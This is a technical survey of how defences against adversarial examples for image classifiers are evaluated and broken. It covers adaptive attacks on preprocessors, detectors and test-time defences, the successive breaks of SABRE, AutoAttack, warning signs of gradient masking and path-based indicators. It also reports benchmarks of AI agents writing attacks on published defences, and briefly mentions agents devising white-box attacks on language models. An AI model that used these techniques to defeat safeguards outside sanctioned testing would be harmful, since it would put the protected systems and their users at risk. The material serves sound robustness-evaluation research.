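The easiest way to test a preprocessor is to attack only the classifier behind it, then run the resulting images through the whole system. This transfer attack mostly tests whether the preprocessor disrupts perturbations computed without taking it into account.

One of the thirteen defences is meant to stop attackers who may change only a few pixels. It compresses each image with a Fourier-type transform and rebuilds it before classification. Its designers showed that this undid adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although 25 are enough to change which digit people see. The compression was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and classifier together. Their attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

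Mixup inference, another of the thirteen, blends the input with random images in a ratio of 60 to 40 and averages the logits over 15 blends. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the strongest base classifier from 42.5% to 63.4% when the attack ignored the blending, and to about 57% under the designers' adaptive attack. That attack averaged the final images from several PGD runs, so if one run raised a pixel by ε and another lowered it by ε, the two changes cancelled. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the blending at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the classifier without the defence.

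Attacking a simplified model is valid if the resulting images also fool the real one, as they did when Zhang and colleagues removed CrossMax. If the images don't fool it, that is weak evidence that the real model is robust. Pintor and colleagues give the example of an evaluation that attacked a model without the defence's JPEG compression.

### Objectives for defences with detectors

Some defences use a detector to reject suspicious inputs. An attack on such a defence succeeds only if the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the input. A detector that rejected everything would block every attack, so researchers compare detectors at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.

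Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can return an image that the defence handles correctly. Two of their cases show how this happens with detectors.

The first detector, from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019), assumes that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than natural images. Let c be the class that the network predicts, i any other class and η random noise. The detector computes

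D_i = [z_c(x) − z_i(x)] − E[z_c(x + η) − z_i(x + η)]

D_i is the predicted class's lead over class i minus its average lead after noise is added. The detector rejects the input if D_i is too high for any i.

The designers tested it with PGD combined with EOT, so their objective was the classification loss averaged over the noise. This makes the wrong prediction survive noise, but nothing stops the lead without noise from growing far beyond that of a natural image. Some invented numbers show the problem:

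| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Smallest change that fools the classifier | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 32 | 8 |

If the threshold is 3, the detector catches all three attacks, and raising the classification loss further may not help.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore stopped maximising the classification loss. They picked a natural image x_t from another class and made the altered image's logits match its logits, which means maximising

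−‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The altered image then has about the same lead as a natural one. The designers had claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. With ten sources, each test has to be more lenient to keep the same false-positive rate. When the attack also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none. The method may work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to steer towards those of another image.

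The other case, asymmetrical adversarial training, adds a separate detector h_i for each class. An ordinary classifier makes a prediction, and the defence accepts the input only if the detector for the predicted class gives it a high enough score. The designers had written an attack for exactly this system:

- While the prediction is correct, maximise max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y.
- Once it is wrong, maximise max_{i≠y} h_i.

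The second line raises the score of whichever wrong-class detector is already highest, but the defence checks only the detector for the predicted class. Suppose the classifier labels a ship as a dog while the cat detector has the highest score among the wrong classes. The attack then uses its limited perturbation to raise the cat detector's score, and the dog detector rejects the image.

The corrected attack chooses a target class t in advance:

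- While z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i is below a small constant κ, maximise it.
- After that, maximise h_t.

Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps for each wrong class and kept the best result. At a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%.

A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and predicts the class whose detector scores highest. Its designers again attacked it by maximising max_{i≠y} h_i, the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class 3, raising both by 4 increases this loss from 3 to 7 without changing the prediction. Maximising the target class's lead first and then its score lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so a much lower figure is unlikely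 but still possible.

An attack with an inconsistent loss can still find adversarial examples. EMPIR, also among the thirteen, takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, knowing that this was not quite the right function, and reduced accuracy to 1.5%. An inconsistent loss is therefore a reason to doubt an attack's result only when the attack fails.

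### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences optimise something anew for every input, either to clean the input or to adjust the network to it. Differentiating through that optimisation is awkward, so their designers have often attacked the static network underneath and transferred the images. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255, except for the defence that corrects activations, where it was 2/255. The last three columns give robust accuracy in per cent:

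| What the defence does | Slowdown | Reported | Re-tested | Static network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation on the network's features | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Corrects the network's activations | 59× | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Moves the image to raise the summed loss for all classes | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
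| Makes predictions agree on altered copies | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Takes one learned cleaning step | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Makes the image look unaltered to a second network | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Restores the structure of natural images | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Croce and colleagues conclude that four of the defences weaken an already robust network. Three of the four differences are 2 points or less, so they are stronger evidence that those defences don't help than that they do harm. The largest loss, 5.5 points, comes from the defence that uses a second network to judge whether an image looks unaltered.

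Some of the inflated figures come from a default setting in AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example or when the network already misclassifies the original. This does no harm when the attacked network is also the one under test, but in a transferred attack it leaves many of the "adversarial" images unaltered. The static network beneath the differential-equation defence resisted AutoAttack on 53.9% of images, so more than half of the images passed to the defence were clean. The defence's accuracy on the transferred images was 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues transferred the highest-loss images from Auto-PGD, whether or not these fooled the static network, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

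The paper that introduced the activation-correcting defence argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, because it would have to push the corrections to zero and differentiate through the optimisation that produced them. Croce and colleagues avoided both steps by letting the defence compute its corrections, then treating them as constants in the backward pass. Their own copy of the defence had 34.5% accuracy under the original transferred attack, compared with the reported 50%. With the new gradients, its accuracy was 9.5% under PGD and 5.6% under Auto-PGD.

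Against the defence that makes predictions agree on altered copies of an image, the attack averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images that the cleaning process produced. BPDA with the identity would use only the final image, which gives the attack less information. Averaging the gradients reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

One of the nine defences could not have added robustness, because it only raised the network's confidence in its own prediction, which leaves the prediction the same apart from rare numerical effects. Under an attack that needs only predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence, and images transferred from the static network lowered both figures to 63.7%. The reported gain arose because the defence had flattened the loss.

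### Returning the last point

PGD can reach an adversarial example and then step away from it. In the earlier one-value example, the margin is lowest at d = 0.03 and the prediction is wrong only between 0.025 and 0.035. Suppose PGD starts at d = 0.008 with a step size of 0.02. It moves to 0.028, which is an adversarial example, then to 0.048, which is not, and keeps alternating between the two. Code that returns only the last point therefore succeeds after 11 steps but fails after 10 or 12.

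Pintor and colleagues found this error in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Their finding applies to the versions they examined, so users need to check what their installed version returns. Wrapping the attack in a function that records the best point the attack visits fixes the error. One of their indicators flags runs in which the error has occurred.

The wrapper should also rank any misclassified point as better than a correctly classified one, even if the correctly classified point has a higher cross-entropy. If the defence includes a detector, the wrapper should check that the detector accepts the point.

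It is hard to say how much this error has inflated published results. On a smooth loss surface with small steps, the last point is usually close to the best. In one evaluation, Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy from just under 20% to under 5% by accepting any adversarial example on the attack path, targeting each wrong class in turn and running the attack five times. They did not measure the effect of each change separately.

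### SABRE

SABRE is a preprocessor that filters noise from an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. A paper accepted at a leading security conference in 2024 claimed that SABRE cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions of SABRE's code, changing about one line each time.

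The published results already showed signs of gradient masking. SABRE kept about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. PGD with 100 steps was also a weaker attack than a single step of FGSM.

The cause was an unnecessary use of BPDA. SABRE's preprocessor was differentiable, but the evaluation code replaced its derivative with that of the identity function, which discarded a useful gradient. After the replacement was removed, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%, and increasing the attack from 7 steps to 100 lowered it to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

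The designers accepted this result and released a revised version that first rounded the pixel values. They said that the rounding had always been part of the defence, though their paper did not mention it. To keep the defence differentiable, they wrote their own rounding function. For a scaled pixel value u, it amounts to

⌊u⌋ + (0 or 1) − c · u

where c is a small constant. The first two terms do the rounding and have a derivative of zero, so the whole function has a derivative of −c. Real rounding never lowers the output when the input rises, but this gradient tells the attack that it does. PGD uses only the sign, so even a tiny c sends it the wrong way.

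This time Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding function. The attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although he had to train the network himself because the designers had not supplied one. On MNIST, where the revised defence rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, it succeeded on only 21% of images. Rounding offers real protection on MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 can't push them past 0.5. But an earlier study had reported a success rate of only 13% against rounding alone, so the rest of SABRE seemed to add no protection.

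The third version rounded values to eight levels inside the preprocessor, made no attempt to provide a usable gradient, and appeared to have 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini removed the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test, which reduced accuracy to 0% on the designers' own trained network. This worked because the models with and without rounding were similar enough for adversarial examples found on one to fool the other.

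The fourth version removed the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the sign of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. He does not explain why the gradients pointed backwards. He sent the resulting images to the designers but says they were unwilling to check them, so the 4% result has less support than the others.

SABRE's designers replied to Carlini's criticism of their evaluation. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed for SABRE to future work. They considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model, but Carlini answers that anyone who can compute gradients can also run an attack that doesn't use them. On the result at a budget of 0.5, they agreed that adversarial examples must exist in theory, but said that this does not guarantee that an attack will find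 them. That is true, but an attack's failure to find them is no reason to call the network robust.

### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. Yao and colleagues partly automated the process with Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches over combinations of components taken from earlier adaptive attacks. Their paper, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), reports tests on 24 defences. The search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest. It can only recombine known components, and Yao and colleagues thought the discovery of truly new attacks could not yet be fully automated.

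Language models can also read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave AI agents 51 implementations of published defences, mostly as researchers had released them, and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises. An agent broke a defence if it cut the accuracy to less than half of that on unaltered images. The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at a conference gives these results:

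| Agent | Exercises broken | Real code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two sets contain different defences, so the gap does not measure the effect of messy code alone. But the results for individual stages suggest that code was a large part of the difficulty. In an earlier round of tests, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

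The agents also made some of the mistakes described above. One gave a non-differentiable component a made-up gradient, which was the sum of the input pixels. PGD then had a non-zero gradient to follow, but it was unrelated to the defence, and the agent never found the right repair.

When an agent breaks a defence, anyone can easily check the result by running the agent's images through the defence. Such a break does not always refute the published claim, because the benchmark sometimes uses simplified versions of defences or poor settings. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust, since in 29 of the 51 cases above the agent never obtained a differentiable model to attack. The language models might also have seen published breaks of some defences in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not noticeably help.

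These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since devised white-box attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods, but it did not test how often agents can break published defences for image classifiers.

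## Warning signs in the results of ordinary attacks

When an attack misses adversarial examples that exist, the evaluation can produce contradictory results, such as a weak attack succeeding where a stronger one fails. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs like this, which evaluators can look for without designing a new attack. Later papers have often treated the list as a checklist that a defence passes or fails.

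### The five signs

All five warning signs rest on the same reasoning. A near-optimal attack, meaning one that finds an adversarial example for almost every image that has one within the budget, must produce certain results. If the actual results differ, the attack is not near-optimal and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

A one-step attack such as FGSM should not succeed more often than an iterative attack with the same perturbation budget. The point FGSM reaches lies within that budget, so a near-optimal iterative attack succeeds wherever FGSM does. When FGSM does better, Athalye and colleagues suspect that the iterative attack is stuck in a local optimum. Steps that are too short or a coding error can also cause this, so the result shows that the iterative attack is weak but not why. Athalye and colleagues also call iterative attacks strictly stronger, but this is true only when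 the iterative attack searches well.

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. This holds for the best attack of each kind, but an evaluation compares particular attacks, such as PGD and SPSA. If only the black-box attack fools the model on some image, the white-box attack has missed an adversarial example. This happened in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, where the adversarially trained version had 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

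An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because it can turn any image into one from another class, so failure is a warning sign. The ballot classifiers showed this sign when the attack used cross-entropy. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is not enough to guarantee success. It lets the attacker turn every image the same grey, so all of them get the same prediction, but with ten equally common classes that prediction is still right for 10% of the images.

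Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget ε. If one of them fools the model, a near-optimal attack would have succeeded on that image too. But random sampling is a very weak search in high dimensions. For example, if a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights of the same size w, FGSM lowers the margin by 3,072εw. A uniformly random change shifts the margin by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 32εw. If the margin is 307εw, FGSM succeeds with a tenth of the budget, but a random change within the full budget succeeds with a probability below 10⁻²⁰.

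A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so if the success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget. Athalye and colleagues also expect a much larger budget to raise success significantly. It usually does, but if every image that the attack fails on at a budget of 0.1 has its nearest adversarial example beyond 0.2, success stays level between the two. A plateau is therefore a reason to suspect the attack, but not proof that it failed.

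Carlini, Athalye and colleagues included most of these checks in their 2019 guidelines for evaluating defences. They also asked researchers to state what the attacker is allowed to do, design adaptive attacks and check that the attacks have converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blame the lack of a reliable procedure that works without tuning the attack to each defence.

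### When no sign appears

A near-optimal attack shows none of these warning signs, but many weak attacks don't either, so the absence of signs doesn't show that an attack is strong. Each sign depends on comparing the result with one from another attack or another budget, and the weakness goes unnoticed if both results are equally bad.

Suppose half of all evaluations use a weak attack, 80% of those show no warning signs, and evaluations with strong attacks never show any. Then 44% of the evaluations without warning signs used a weak attack. Nobody knows the real percentages, but some examples suggest that weak attacks often go unnoticed.

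*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports most of these comparisons for 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows six of the networks. Every column but the last gives robust accuracy in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise. The last column compares the directions of two attacks and is explained below.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | PGD, unlimited budget | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity |
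|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.064 |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.066 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.121 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 0.447 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 0.481 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 0.719 |

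Gradient clipping limits the size of the gradients that update the weights in training. PGD left this network with 11.5% accuracy and AutoAttack left it with none, so PGD missed an adversarial example on more than a tenth of the images. Yet PGD beat both FGSM and SPSA, always succeeded without a limit, and did better at 16/255 than at 8/255. None of the four signs that these tests could reveal was there. (Gomes did not test random sampling.)

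On the feature scattering network, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 28.5 points. The only warning sign was that SPSA lowered accuracy by half a point more than PGD did, which could easily be chance. The adversarial interpolation network showed a clearer sign, because the attack still failed on 4% of images with no limit on the perturbation size. But when Ma and colleagues tested a network trained the same way, PGD without a limit succeeded on every image, so this sign depends on the attack's settings.

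A warning sign also applies only to the attack that shows it. On the network trained with FGSM, accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5% when the budget doubled to 16/255, a sign that FGSM was failing. PGD reduced accuracy to zero at both budgets, so an evaluation with PGD would have correctly shown that the network was not robust.

Some evaluations that show none of these warning signs are sound. Athalye and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues had run all of these tests on their adversarially trained network, and their claims about it held up.

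### Parametric noise injection

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used it as a sufficient test anyway, and they provide a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds noise to a layer's weights or outputs every time the network runs. It replaces each value v with

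v + α · η

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's values. The network learns the factor α during adversarial training. According to Popovic and colleagues, the defence passes all five checks in its designers' own paper.

They trained two kinds of network with and without the noise. The first was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes. The second was DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000. They attacked each network with 10 steps of PGD from 5 starts, then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S. The ranges cover different ways of adding the noise, and all figures are robust accuracy in per cent:

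| Network | Budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.4 | 66.6–70.3 | 59.0–62.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.9 | 55.1–63.4 | 42.6–48.0 |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 42.3 | 44.5–44.8 | 40.6–41.1 |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.2 | 30.0–31.1 | 25.9–26.1 |

All 16 noisy networks did better than the noise-free version under PGD but worse under PGD with EOT. The noise therefore made the networks slightly less robust, and their remaining robustness probably came from adversarial training.

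EOT has to be combined with a strong enough attack. Under FGSM with EOT, seven of the 16 noisy networks still beat the noise-free version, including all six based on DeiT-S. An evaluator who added EOT only to FGSM would have concluded that the noise helped DeiT-S.

The checklist probably misses the noise because it weakens both attacks in each comparison. FGSM and PGD use the same noisy gradients, and a black-box attack gets noisy outputs.

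The counterexample is incomplete because the networks that passed the checks are not the ones that failed under EOT. Popovic and colleagues took the passing results from the original paper and do not report running all five checks on their own networks. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that even the longer list could miss some cases.

### AutoAttack

The signs are more informative if the attacks being compared are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Croce and Hein chose the four attacks in AutoAttack partly for this variety:

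- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps from one start.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss takes 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and also tries nine target classes.
- Square, the gradient-free random search, uses up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein used it with fixed settings to test more than 50 models. For 13 of the 49 deterministic models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure, and for eight it was more than 30 points below.

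They also ran nine tests on defences with random components, using a modified version that averages 20 gradients per step and leaves out FAB. FAB's images lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a little randomness can undo the attack. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure in seven of the nine.

Using different attacks was necessary because three of the four failed badly on at least one deterministic network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same network, Square up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points worse.

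Disagreement between the four attacks can be a warning. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no adversarial examples and the best gradient attack left 32.34% accuracy, but Square, which uses no gradients, left 20.44%. All four together left 18.50%. Square's success suggested that the gradients were misleading and that a better attack might lower accuracy further, as Tramèr and colleagues' attack did.

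The RobustBench leaderboard flags an evaluation as potentially unreliable if Square finds adversarial examples that AutoAttack's gradient attacks missed. The AutoAttack software gives similar warnings, for example if a model's output changes between runs or its gradients are zero.

A warning sign can appear even when most of the measured robustness is real. Square, which uses no gradients, beat all three gradient attacks on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. One of those networks has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its measured accuracy was 94.88% under the best gradient attack, 93.97% under Square and 93.96% under AutoAttack. The gradient attacks therefore missed some adversarial examples, but the best of them overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at most 1.56 percentage points.

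The four attacks can also all fail on the same model, as they largely did on Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble with front ends and on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

In 2026, AutoAttack is still a standard measure for adversarially trained networks, and Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark*, for example, relies on it. Researchers who test diffusion-based purifiers rely more on PGD with EOT, which Lee and Kim found stronger against DiffPure. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences.

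### Plots and degrees of masking

A plot of the loss around an image can suggest why an attack fails. Gomes moved images along their gradient and plotted the average loss. The loss rose quickly and stayed high on undefended networks, and rose much less on adversarially trained ones. On networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell steeply, so a large step overshot the peak.

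These plots show one line, or at best a two-dimensional slice, through a space with 3,072 dimensions, so they can miss adversarial examples. For the toy classifier with the extra unit, the loss along the gradient from the original input rises in a straight line to the edge of the budget, as it does for the linear classifier, but the adversarial example lies in another direction. A jagged plot is therefore good evidence of a difficult surface, but an attack can still miss an adversarial example when the plot is smooth.

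Gomes also tried to measure masking by degree instead of treating it as present or absent. The proposed measures include the size of the gradient and the error of a straight-line approximation to the logits. The two that Gomes recommends are the similarity between perturbations from consecutive PGD steps and the similarity between the changes made by FGSM and PGD:

FGSM–PGD similarity = E[ cos(δ_FGSM, δ_PGD) ]

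Here δ is the change each attack makes to the image. A low value means the gradient at the original image points in a poor direction. Both measures take much less computation than AutoAttack. They were low for the networks where FGSM did much worse than PGD or AutoAttack.

That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because a measure of how far FGSM and PGD diverge will be related to how differently they perform. The similarity scores also don't show how much PGD overestimates robustness. In the table above, the network trained with FGSM has almost the lowest similarity, yet PGD breaks it completely. The feature scattering network scores much higher, although PGD misses adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the images.

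The undefended ResNet-18 has lower similarity than any of the networks Gomes identified as masked, but PGD fools it on every image, so its gradients clearly lead to adversarial examples. The measures seem to detect how quickly the gradient changes direction, and rapid changes are common in ordinary networks too. Gomes also found that scores depend on the architecture, and suggests comparing each network with a robust one of the same architecture.

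### Two recent evaluations

Some researchers still conclude that gradients are not masked when the curve of robust accuracy against attack steps is flat. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) propose a form of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from earlier passes through the training data. They ran PGD with increasing numbers of steps on a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. Using 20 starts of 40 steps each lowered it to 51.82%. They concluded that the attack was reaching its potential and that the gradients were not obfuscated.

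The flat curve shows that PGD had converged with these settings, which rules out too few steps as the main problem. But the robust accuracy it converged to may still be wrong. On Ma and colleagues' adversarial interpolation network, PGD also levelled off far above the true robust accuracy.

Mahdi and colleagues provide better evidence in the same paper, for a network trained longer with the same method. Its accuracy was 52.97% under PGD with 40 steps and 5 starts, 50.89% with the CW loss and 49.79% under AutoAttack. Changing the loss lowered accuracy far more than the extra steps had. But the gap of about 3 points between PGD and AutoAttack is within the range of 2.3 to 5.5 points they measured for other adversarially trained networks. Severe masking is therefore unlikely, mainly because of AutoAttack's result.

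Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, used warning signs as a condition for claiming robustness. They tested a small simulated quantum classifier that detects false data in power-grid measurements. For each combination of ten random seeds and five versions of the model, they checked one example in four ways:

1. PGD with a budget 20 times larger than the largest one tested must fool the model.
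2. SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD, apart from a tiny tolerance.
3. The reported loss must never fall as the budget grows.
4. PGD must reach a higher loss than a random change.

Friedewald and colleagues would make no robustness claim for a given seed and version if any check failed. All 50 combinations passed. They rightly use the checks only to rule out claims, and they say that passing is not evidence of worst-case robustness.

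The checks were less demanding than the perfect score suggests. The reported loss could not fall at larger budgets, because the code kept the strongest attack from any smaller budget. This is a sensible way to report results, but it hides the drop in loss that the check is meant to detect. In the separate PGD runs, the loss did fall at some larger budget in five of 40 distinct cases.

Testing one example per combination is also a weak check. If an attack fails on 20% of inputs, a single example misses the problem 80% of the time. The attack changes only ten numbers per input, so a large random sample would have covered the allowed perturbations far more thoroughly than it could for an image.

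## Indicators computed from the path of an attack

The warning signs in the previous section come from comparing attacks, so they can miss a fault that weakens all the attacks equally. Pintor and colleagues instead check how a single attack ran. They define six binary indicators, each of which tests for one kind of fault on one input.

| Indicator | Raises a flag when | Likely fault | Suggested fix |
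|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the input is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | A non-differentiable or numerically unstable component | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at nearby points differs by 10% or more on average | Random choices or a jagged loss surface | EOT, or averaging over nearby inputs |
| Silent success | The attack visits an adversarial example but returns a point that is not one | An error in the attack's code | Return the best point |
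| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total gain in loss comes in the last ten steps | Too few steps, or steps that are too short | More or longer steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the surrogate but not the real model | The attack ignores part of the defence | A better surrogate, or a loss that covers the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation budget | The loss leads to a poor local maximum | A different loss |

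### Checks before the attack

The first two indicators can be computed without running an attack. The check for unavailable gradients catches a rounding step or a saturated softmax, but only if every entry of the gradient is zero or the software reports an error. It misses gradients that point the wrong way. For example, the second version of SABRE used a rounding function with a small negative slope, so its gradient was neither zero nor missing.

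The check for unstable predictions compares the loss L₀ at the input with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points very close to it:

V = min( (1/100) Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 )

If L₀ is 0.50 and the loss nearby differs from it by 0.20 on average, V is 0.4, above the threshold of 0.1. If the model uses randomness, V also reflects differences between runs. V might therefore have flagged parametric noise injection, the defence that passed the older checklist, but Pintor and colleagues did not test this.

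V is relative to L₀, so the same roughness can give different scores. When L₀ is 4.00, an average difference of 0.20 gives a V of only 0.05, which is not flagged. With the margin loss, L₀ is close to zero near a decision boundary, so even a smooth model can be flagged there.

Pintor and colleagues' sampling method is also ambiguous. In the main text, they draw the nearby points from an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.001, but in the appendix pseudo-code, they change each input value independently by up to 0.0005. On a CIFAR-10 image, that produces an ℓ2 change of about 0.016, 16 times the radius.

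Pintor and colleagues chose the 10% threshold after measuring V on ten inputs for each of nine models. The average V was 0.41 for the k-winners-take-all network, 1 for a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, and at most about 0.03 for the other seven, so the exact threshold hardly matters on these models. However, they demonstrated the indicators on the same nine models, so those results are not an independent test of the threshold.

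### Checks on a finished run

The silent success indicator detects when an attack library returns the last point on the path, which is not adversarial, and discards an earlier point that was. It has no threshold because it only checks whether the path contains a discarded adversarial example.

Incomplete optimisation asks whether the attack was still making progress when it stopped. Let Bᵢ be the highest loss that the attack has reached by step i, and n the number of steps. The score is the share of the total gain that came in the last ten steps:

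D = (Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁₀) / (Bₙ − B₀)

If the best loss rises by 1.5 over the whole run and by 0.3 in the last ten steps, D is 0.2, far above the threshold of 0.01. The threshold is strict, since an attack of n steps that gains equally at every step has a D of 10/n and needs more than 1,000 steps to avoid a flag.

A ten-step attack that makes any progress has a score of 1 because the last ten steps are the whole run. The flag then shows that the run was short and does not measure convergence. The score also does not show why the loss stopped improving. In the earlier one-value example, PGD with steps of 0.02 alternates forever between two points with the same loss. Its best loss never improves after the first step, so any run of 11 steps or more scores zero, even though the steps are too long and the attack has missed an adversarial example. Auto-PGD can also have a low score only because it has shortened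 its steps by the end.

The pseudo-code in the appendix computes D slightly differently. It divides by the full range of the loss, including any values below the starting loss, so an attack whose loss falls far below its start gets a lower score. If the loss in the example had also fallen 1.5 below its start, the score would be 0.1 instead of 0.2.

The transfer failure indicator is meant to show when an attack is not adaptive, a question researchers otherwise judge case by case. It applies when the attacker used a surrogate, which may be the target without its detector or preprocessor, and it flags attacks that succeed on the surrogate but fail on the target. It does not flag an attack that fails on both, or one that runs on the complete defence but maximises a badly chosen loss.

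### Removing the budget

For the last indicator, the evaluator repeats the attack without the projection step that limits the size of the perturbation. An adversarial example certainly exists without this limit, so Pintor and colleagues interpret failure as a sign that the attack is stuck in a poor region, often a flat one.

However, an attack without a budget still can't go further than its steps carry it. The original attack on the diverse ensemble was too short to reach the edge of its budget, so removing the budget changed nothing. The attack failed on three of ten inputs, which shows only that the run was too short. Removing the budget also doesn't help in the one-value example with steps of 0.02, where the remedy is shorter steps rather than the suggested new loss.

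### The order of the checks

Pintor and colleagues arrange the indicators in a protocol, so that the evaluator repairs the gradients before spending computation on a full attack.

1. Choose the model, the attack, its settings and the number of inputs.
2. Compute the first two indicators on a small random subset, ten inputs in their experiments. If even one input raises a flag, apply BPDA or EOT.
3. Run the attack on all inputs.
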